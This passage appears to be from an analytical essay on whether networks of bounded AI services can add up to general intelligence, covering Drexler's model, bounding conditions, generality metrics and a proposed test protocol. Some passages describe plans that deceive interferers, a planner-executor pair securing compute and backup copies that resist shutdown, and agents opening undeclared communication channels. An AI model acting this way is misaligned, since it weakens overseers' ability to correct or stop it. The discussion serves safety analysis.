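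Qiao and colleagues also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in one response or worked in a loop, choosing one operation, calculating it and writing the result back into the stored expression. At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or did worse, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The loop also made many model calls per expression instead of one, so the two methods didn't use equal compute.

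What a network can compute also depends on the kind of memory it has. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, analyses agents that break a task into subtasks, finish each one and pass a short result back up. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, these agents are weaker than a Turing machine. They become Turing complete when they can look up any of their own earlier results, provided the lookup system keeps track of where each result belongs. The proof in *Neural Paging* (2026) similarly assumes an outside memory that grows with the input. A shared notebook would provide this kind of memory, but the filter assistant's search of published papers wouldn't, because its services can't write to the literature.

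Memory also can reduce the work a job takes. Suppose a job has 30 intermediate results, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. An agent that can't store results has to recalculate each one every time it needs it. The work then doubles with each result, from 1 unit for the first to more than 500 million for the thirtieth. With stored results, the whole job takes 435 lookups.

These proofs show that limits on the parts don't, in principle, limit what the whole can compute. Anyone who claims that a network of limited services can never become general therefore needs another premise. But the proofs don't show that any particular network does something useful. NAND gates connected at random will almost certainly compute nothing useful, and a universal machine needs a program to do anything.

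Universality also doesn't make a computation practical. There are 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> different rules for turning n bits into one, far more than there are small circuits, so most rules need roughly 2<sup>n</sup>/n gates. For 100 bits, that is about 10<sup>28</sup>. The useful rules may need far fewer gates, but someone still has to find circuits for them. Language models can help because they can write programs. A network with a loop, a memory and a good code-writing service has both a universal machine and a supply of programs to run on it.

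### A planner and an executor

Rohin Shah gave an example in which two bounded services together handle a job of any length. A planner works for an hour and returns a plan. An executor takes a partly completed plan and carries out the next step. Each fits his definition of a service, but he described the combination as generally intelligent. He initially said the pair would lack convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any long-term goal, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off.

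A critic asked why the planner's time limit would stop it from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. The limit restricts how long the planner runs, not what the plan contains. Shah agreed he had been wrong, and said the subgoals would now be "one level up", in the plan instead of the services. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, though he couldn't say exactly why. People can read a plan before anyone acts on it, and can ask for one that interprets a request sensibly. These measures don't help if a developer in a hurry sends plans straight to the executor, as the critic expected some to do.

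Suppose the laboratory asks for cheap desalination in every coastal town by 2040. The planner writes a 5,000-step plan to a file and stops after its first hour. A timer starts the executor once an hour, and the executor keeps nothing between calls. Neither service pursues the project on its own, but the file and the timer keep it going. The system as a whole is therefore an agent, because it pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions.

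Whether the goal is the network's own depends on who can change it. If the staff can replace the file and the executor continues with the new plan, the goal is still the laboratory's. This is less clear if the executor asks for a new plan whenever a step fails, and the planner has to infer the aim from the old plan. If each new plan has a 99% chance of preserving the original aim, the chance that the aim survives 100 rounds of replanning is about 37%.

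A sensible plan for a long project might also include paying for the computing account in advance and keeping a copy of the file on a second machine. These ordinary precautions gather resources and make the project harder to switch off. The pair can therefore pursue and protect a long-term aim even though neither service has a lasting aim. Drexler recommends studying connected services both as engineering designs and as possible agents, so that developers can recognise such behaviour before it causes harm.

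### What keeps a network bounded

Drexler points out that even when nobody understands how a component works inside, its developers can control its computing resources, its communication channels and how much it can change. They can control the same things for a whole network.

Suppose a network has s services, each of which takes at most T steps. The developers fix in advance which service passes results to which, and no path leads back to an earlier service. If each service runs once per request, the network takes at most sT steps. In the filter assistant, each run can count as a separate service. Its 84 runs are one retrieval, forty searches, forty checks, one transfer and two orchestrator runs, one at the start and one at the end. If each run takes at most 500 steps, the assistant stops within 42,000 steps, whatever the laboratory asks for.

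The limit depends on each service running only once. If every service could start a fresh run of every later service, each added service would double the total number of runs. Thirty services could then produce more than 500 million runs without any loop.

If the orchestrator can start another round whenever the checker rejects all forty designs, the total becomes 42,000 steps multiplied by the number of rounds, which no limit on an individual service restricts. If every round starts from nothing, the assistant only gets more attempts at the same problem. With a shared notebook, the fiftieth round can build on the previous 49, so the assistant can work through a line of reasoning far too long for any one service.

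A total budget stops even a network with loops. If all runs share a budget of 100,000 steps, the filter assistant can finish two rounds and part of a third. But any fixed budget may cut off some searches that would have succeeded with more steps. No general method can distinguish these from hopeless searches, because Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish.

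Typed interfaces accept only values of a declared kind, such as "pass" or "fail". Forty such verdicts carry at most 40 bits. An explanation of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry about 16,600 bits, enough for instructions or a computer program. The filter assistant's checker returns a reason with each verdict, so its interface limits very little.

The last condition is that no service can create or retrain services. If each service could build two more before it stopped, and each of those could do the same, one service would become 2,047 services after ten generations, all within their own limits. The number s would no longer be fixed, so sT would no longer limit the total. Retraining also gets around the limit, because it can increase what a service achieves in each step.

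| Condition | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed order of calls, with no loops, and one run per service | Endless retries and replanning | The network can't respond when an experiment gives a surprising result |
| Little memory between calls | Work that builds up over many calls | The network repeats calculations and forgets what it learned on long projects |
| Typed interfaces | Instructions hidden in results, and uses the designers didn't intend | Services can't explain a failure or report something unexpected |
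| One total budget | Runs that never end, however the services connect | Some hard problems stay unsolved just short of an answer |
| No creating or retraining of services | New abilities that people didn't add | A request for a lease waits until a developer builds a lease service |

A network that meets all five conditions does a limited amount of work, but it may still be broadly competent. For example, one call to a general language model can produce a lease without breaking any of them. The conditions therefore help more with Drexler's concern about lasting aims than with the claim that a network improves only on chosen axes. That claim also requires the services themselves to be narrow, and most current ones run on general models. The conditions also apply only to steps inside the network, not to their effects outside it. Sending one email takes few steps, but it can set off months of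 work elsewhere.

### Whether the limits last

Each condition has drawbacks, so developers have a reason to relax it whenever a competitor does better without it. Limits can also fail without anyone deciding to relax them. Imas and colleagues cite tests in 2026 in which agents set up undeclared communication channels, so a limit on declared interfaces may not limit what services exchange.

The largest change would come from networks that do AI research, since these could extend their own abilities. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could improve AI systems, and stopping each would take a different restriction. First, systems can write better code and designs for their successors, which a ban on creating and retraining services would prevent. Second, they can save proofs, software tools and notes so that later systems don't have to repeat the work. This requires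 no new services or weights, so only a limit on memory would stop it. Third, a group can divide its work more finely and use the resources this saves to add more specialists, which requires a call graph that can change.

AI companies have begun to measure the first of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

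The rise may overstate how much the agents improved. According to the news site Infobae (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. But researchers would probably give them harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

People also still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people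 with all the ideas they named.

OpenAI's staff also kept control of the main decisions. In September, the company said that people set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Also in September, OpenAI said that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, so it presumably expects people to decide and intervene less over time.

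Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

Other evidence is less dramatic. In July, METR (2026) described attempts to have agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents achieved little, at a cost of more than $10,000. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predict, and that the gap is widening. The NanoGPT runs were preliminary and covered one heavily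 optimised task, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole. Even if Naam is right, agents that can finish only short tasks could still speed up research a great deal if researchers gave them enough of those tasks.

### The pressure to remove people

Gwern's point that human approval becomes the slowest step applies to research too. By Amdahl's law, if agents instantly do 46% of the work and people do the rest, research goes at most 1.85 times as fast. At 90% the limit is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. A company therefore gains most by removing the last few human steps. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI's 46% covers tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over.

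Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy, as tasks that still need people become bottlenecks. There are already signs of it at OpenAI. When the company asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. Some delays would remain even without people, since large training runs, chip factories and physical experiments take time. Genewein and colleagues also think that self-improvement could stall if nobody can test general ability quickly enough to tell whether a new system is better.

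Drexler argued in 2019 that people could oversee this process without slowing it down. He distinguished basic research, such as the search for better training methods, from developing products that act in the world. Basic research could run quickly with little human guidance while people monitored it from outside. Product development needs much more guidance, but he saw that as part of making something useful, because developers have to find out what customers want.

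This works best when basic research produces parts that people must assemble before anyone can use them. A general language model is much closer to a finished product, and a better one can improve every service at once. The laboratory could keep all five conditions for its filter assistant, with the same 84 runs and 42,000 steps, and still find that a supplier's update had given the assistant new abilities.

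## How to test whether a network is generally intelligent

The laboratory can't tell from the filter assistant's design how general the assistant is, so it has to run tests. Researchers have proposed several measures of generality, mostly for single models, and each can give misleading results for a network.

### Ten abilities and an average

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, turns the comparison with a well-educated adult into a score out of 100. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Ten abilities are worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The tests resemble those psychologists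 give people, such as retelling a story after a delay.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing memories. Newer models have surpassed both, so the scores are useful here mainly as an example of uneven abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one ability hides a gap in another. Developers give a model a very long context to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. The filter assistant's retrieval service also makes up for unreliable recall, so when it finds the right paper, a test of chemistry facts can't show whether the model knew the answer. The gap reappears when the collection holds nothing relevant, for example when someone asks what the staff learned from last week's failed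 experiment.

Krakauer (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. He argues that most of what makes people clever comes from tools such as writing and mathematics. He is right that the tools should count when a laboratory wants to know what its network can do. But a laboratory that wants to predict how the network will cope with tasks its tools don't cover has to include such tasks in the test.

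*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether an ability counts if a system shows it only when prompted. That matters for Drexler's network, which shows its abilities only on request.

### Averages that penalise gaps

An ordinary average lets a high score in one ability make up for a zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall and still store no memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the average. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p:

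(average of s<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

where s is the score on each ability. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. Fourati's final score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

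The first two rows of this table are invented networks, and the last uses Fourati's figures.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 90% on nine abilities and 5% on the tenth | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Network with 70% on all ten | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% |

The network with the gap scores higher on the ordinary average, while the even one scores higher on the other two. GPT-5's final score is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

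A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had counted GPT-5's zero for storing memories as 1%, its geometric mean would have been 39% instead of 16%, although the difference between 0% and 1% is hardly measurable on a memory test. As support, he notes that 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

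A single score, however it is calculated, can't distinguish a service that fills one gap in a network from a change that improves everything. Suppose a developer gives GPT-5 a notebook service that raises its memory score from 0% to 30% and changes nothing else. The ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. The larger rise may be a fair estimate of how much more useful the system has become, since a missing ability can limit all the others, but the developer has added only one bounded ability. A test of bounded amplification therefore needs the separate scores.

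### A general factor in models

Psychologists use a common factor, g, to describe how people's abilities vary together. Krakauer looked for an equivalent in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

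His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted mix of test scores that differs most from one model to another, and measures how much of the total variation it accounts for. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five tests are uncorrelated, each factor accounts for 20% of the variance, so the first factor has to account for much more than that to suggest general intelligence. Krakauer's first factor accounted for 90%.

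Part of that figure reflects improvement over time, because developers build each new model to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together. The share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. By the formula, the typical correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.71, which is still high. The share was 64% among four later models on four tests, but that is too few models to support any conclusion. Krakauer saw signs of a second factor, separating long reasoning from broad recall, but it did not pass his statistical test.

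A larger study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found a similarly strong factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It also warns that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, which would produce a strong factor whether or not models had a general ability.

Krakauer attributes the decline to changes in how companies build models. At first they all made larger models with more data, so every ability improved together. Later they specialised, and tools such as code interpreters took over routine procedures. Suppose developers give a calculator to some weak models and some strong ones. Arithmetic scores then depend mostly on which models have one, so they no longer correlate with scores on history or chemistry. This weakens the general factor even though no model has lost any ability.

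This explanation is plausible, but Krakauer didn't test it by comparing the same models with and without tools. Most of the benchmarks were designed for models working alone, and each period he compared contains only seven models.

A common factor also doesn't measure how high the abilities are. Three networks that score 10%, 20% and 30% on every test have a perfect common factor, but all three are poor. Three networks that score above 90% on everything, each with slightly different strengths, may have no common factor and still be very general. Kilov's archipelago of experts could be like this. So Krakauer's result doesn't show that AI is becoming less general as it gains tools. It is more relevant to whether improvement in one ability tends to come with improvement in others.

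### A general factor in groups of people

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied the same idea to teams in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, one factor, which they called c for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation among 40 groups, and the next factor accounted for 18%.

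The c score also predicted how well groups did on a new task. Each group in the first study finished by playing checkers against a computer. Groups' c scores had a correlation of 0.52 with their results, while members' average intelligence had no significant correlation with them. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the talking more equally.

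The formula lets us compare these groups with Krakauer's models, since both studies used five tests. The last column assumes that every pair of tests has the same correlation.

| Who took the tests | First factor's share | Typical correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Seven models, April to September 2024 | 77% | 0.71 |
| 40 groups of three people | 43% | 0.29 |

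The general factor in groups of people, called c, is much weaker than the one in models, and researchers disagree about whether it exists. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. How a group worked together was the best predictor of c, ahead of the members' individual skill.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) were more sceptical in *g versus c*. Across eight samples, the correlation between c and performance on a separate task averaged 0.26, so c explained about 7% of the variance in groups' performance on that task. They judged that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. No independent attempt to reproduce the factor had fully succeeded, though every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors had.

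Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, add that the larger meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues used only studies by Woolley's own research group, about half of them published. They tested 29 groups of students, also a small sample, and found that two factors, resembling acquired knowledge and reasoning, fitted better than one. They also cite Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and several factors for planning and creative work. The choice of tasks can therefore determine whether a group seems to have a general ability.

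Someone could run this experiment on AI by building a hundred networks from different services and orchestrators and giving them all the same varied tasks. If a network's results on some tasks predicted its results on others, even after allowing for the strength of its models, the way its parts were connected would be of some help across different tasks. No one seems to have published such a study.

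### Two million agents on one website

The closest published large-scale test is in *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of MoltBook, a social media site where more than two million AI agents write posts and comments. The researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, and waited for other agents to respond. The agents' discussions reached the right answer to three questions (0.14%). Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%.

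The agents failed mostly because they did not reply, and 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks to find out where cooperation broke down. They posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Only ten posts drew a response from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. They also started 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to add the next number. Six of the 17 replies were right.

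The agents could combine information but rarely tried to. This is good evidence that a huge number of capable agents doesn't by itself make a capable network. It is much weaker evidence about networks with an orchestrator, since the orchestrator can require its services to answer. The order of the tests is worth copying, because when a network fails a hard problem, its agents may be unable to reason together or may never have passed on a message.

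### The patchwork criterion

Tomašev and colleagues would look for tasks that the network can solve and no member can solve alone. They would also track over time how complex a task the best groups of agents can handle, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

A designer can meet the criterion's main requirement just by dividing up the tools, so the network should be compared with a single agent that has all of them. The comparison also has to cover domains that the network's builders did not prepare for, but the criterion doesn't specify how many would be enough.

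### A test for the filter assistant

The laboratory could run a test that combines these ideas:

1. **Declare the axes.** The builders write down which abilities each service should improve before anyone runs a test. Four services and ten domains give 40 possible effects. If each has a 5% chance of appearing by luck, about two will, and a builder who looks afterwards can always find a story for them.
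2. **Hold out whole domains.** Some domains should be ones the builders never used while developing the network, such as leases and board games. The underlying model has read about both, so the games should be new inventions.
3. **Mix the kinds of task.** *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* uses a classification by the psychologist Ivan Steiner. On disjunctive tasks, one member's right answer is enough, and on compensatory tasks, the group averages many estimates. Forty searchers have a built-in advantage on both, so the test should also include long chains of reasoning.
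4. **Run a single-agent baseline.** One agent gets the same model, tools and total budget, including the tokens that the network spends on reading messages. It may also write and save its own tools.
5. **Test each service alone in every domain.** This shows whether the parts are really limited or are general models with narrow instructions.
6. **Remove one service at a time.** The others receive its budget, so that a drop in performance reflects the missing function and not a smaller budget.
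7. **Change the orchestrator.** At least three should each run the whole network and every reduced version.
8. **Repeat the test** whenever someone adds a service, updates a model or changes what the network may remember or build.

Testing the whole network of four services and its four reduced versions with each of three orchestrators takes 15 set-ups. Adding the single agent and each of the four services alone brings the total to 20. Running every set-up on 300 tasks in each of ten domains would take 60,000 runs, or $120,000 at $2 a run. An AI company could afford to do this often, unlike a small laboratory.

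### Reading the results

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. The top two rows give the share of tasks solved. The other rows give the percentage points the network loses when someone removes a service, so a negative number means it did better without that service. All the figures are for one orchestrator.

| A local gain (invented numbers) | Questions on published results | Filter designs | Leases (held out) | New board games (held out) |
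|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, same budget | 50% | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Whole network | 72% | 55% | 59% | 36% |
| Lost without retrieval | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost without the forty searchers | 0 | 14 | −1 | 1 |
| Lost without the checker | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost without transfer | 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The network beats the single agent by 22 and 25 points in the domains it was built for, but its advantage elsewhere is negligible. With 300 tasks in each cell, a difference of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance, so this test can't confirm that the transfer service helps. Testing the same tasks in both versions would make smaller differences detectable.

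For filter designs, the four losses add up to 39 points, more than the total gain of 25, because the services depend on one another. Forty designs are of little use without a checker to choose among them. Conversely, if two services do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. When the losses don't add up to the total gain, the laboratory should also remove services in pairs.

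Now suppose the laboratory adds a service-builder like the one in Drexler's model.

| A general gain (invented numbers) | Questions on published results | Filter designs | Leases (held out) | New board games (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, same budget | 50% | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Whole network | 75% | 60% | 82% | 61% |
| Lost without retrieval | 21 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Lost without the forty searchers | 1 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
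| Lost without the checker | 3 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Lost without transfer | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost without the service-builder | 3 | 5 | 21 | 24 |

The network now beats the single agent by 22 points on leases and 26 on games that nobody had prepared it for. Almost all of that advantage disappears without the service-builder, so the network's breadth comes mainly from that one part, as Ngo would expect. The result would look more like a patchwork if several services each accounted for some of the gain and none could do well on leases and games alone.

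A better underlying model would probably raise the scores in the first two rows of either table, making the whole system more general without showing that connecting the services had done so. The laboratory should therefore track the gap between the two rows as well as the scores. If the gap in held-out domains stays near zero as the network grows from four services to eight and then sixteen, the gains are still local. If it widens steadily, the network is becoming more general, even if no single test shows the change.

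### What zero successes can show

Suppose the laboratory randomly picks 300 tasks that lie outside the declared axes and that the single agent has failed, and the network solves none of them. The network's true success rate on such tasks might still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When the network solves none of the tasks, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks.

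| Independent trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to the kind of task that the laboratory sampled. If all 300 tasks came from three domains, the laboratory has learned little about any others. If each domain counts as one trial, three failures are still consistent with the network succeeding in up to 63% of all domains. The number of domains therefore matters more for a claim about generality than the number of tasks in each, so with a fixed budget, 30 domains of ten tasks would be better than three domains of 100.

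The laboratory may also pick tasks that "the single agent has failed" only by bad luck. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail it three times running about half the time. The network might then solve the task by luck and seem to have a new ability. The laboratory should therefore run the single agent again on the chosen tasks, with as many attempts as the network gets.

The bound covers only the orchestrators and budgets that someone has tried, and no formula can extend it to the smarter orchestrator that Tomašev and colleagues worry about. The best precaution is to have some of the orchestrators designed by people who want the network to succeed. A larger budget can also change the result. If a network has a 1% chance of solving a task on each run, and a verifier can recognise the right answer, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of solving it.

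### What would count against each position

| Position | Result that would count against it | How a defender could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised services improve only particular abilities | The network repeatedly beats the single agent in held-out domains, with several orchestrators | One of the services was general, so the network did not consist of specialists |
| Services can supply general capability without a general agent | The network handles a wide range of requests only when some part, or the network as a whole, keeps pursuing its own aims between requests | Better-designed services would not need this |
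| A network of limited agents can itself be generally intelligent | One agent with all the tools and the same budget matches the network in every domain, even as the network grows | The right orchestrator or mix of agents does not exist yet |
| Services are either too weak to matter or already general | Services that fail outside their own jobs together match a strong general agent across many valuable tasks | The tasks were too easy to need general intelligence |

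Drexler's position also predicts broad success, so to test it the laboratory would need logs of what the network does after delivering an answer. It could also delete every stored plan and goal between requests, keep the factual notes, and see whether the network can still handle many kinds of unfamiliar work. If it can, that supports Drexler. If it does much worse, the laboratory would have to check that it hadn't also deleted useful knowledge, since plans often contain both goals and knowledge.

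The replies in the last column are not equally good. A defender can explain away any result by saying afterwards that one of the services was general, unless each service was tested alone beforehand. No such test can rule out a better orchestrator, so the patchwork hypothesis is the hardest of the four to refute. Its defenders could make it easier to test by stating in advance with how many services, on what budget and in which domains they expect the network to outperform a single agent.
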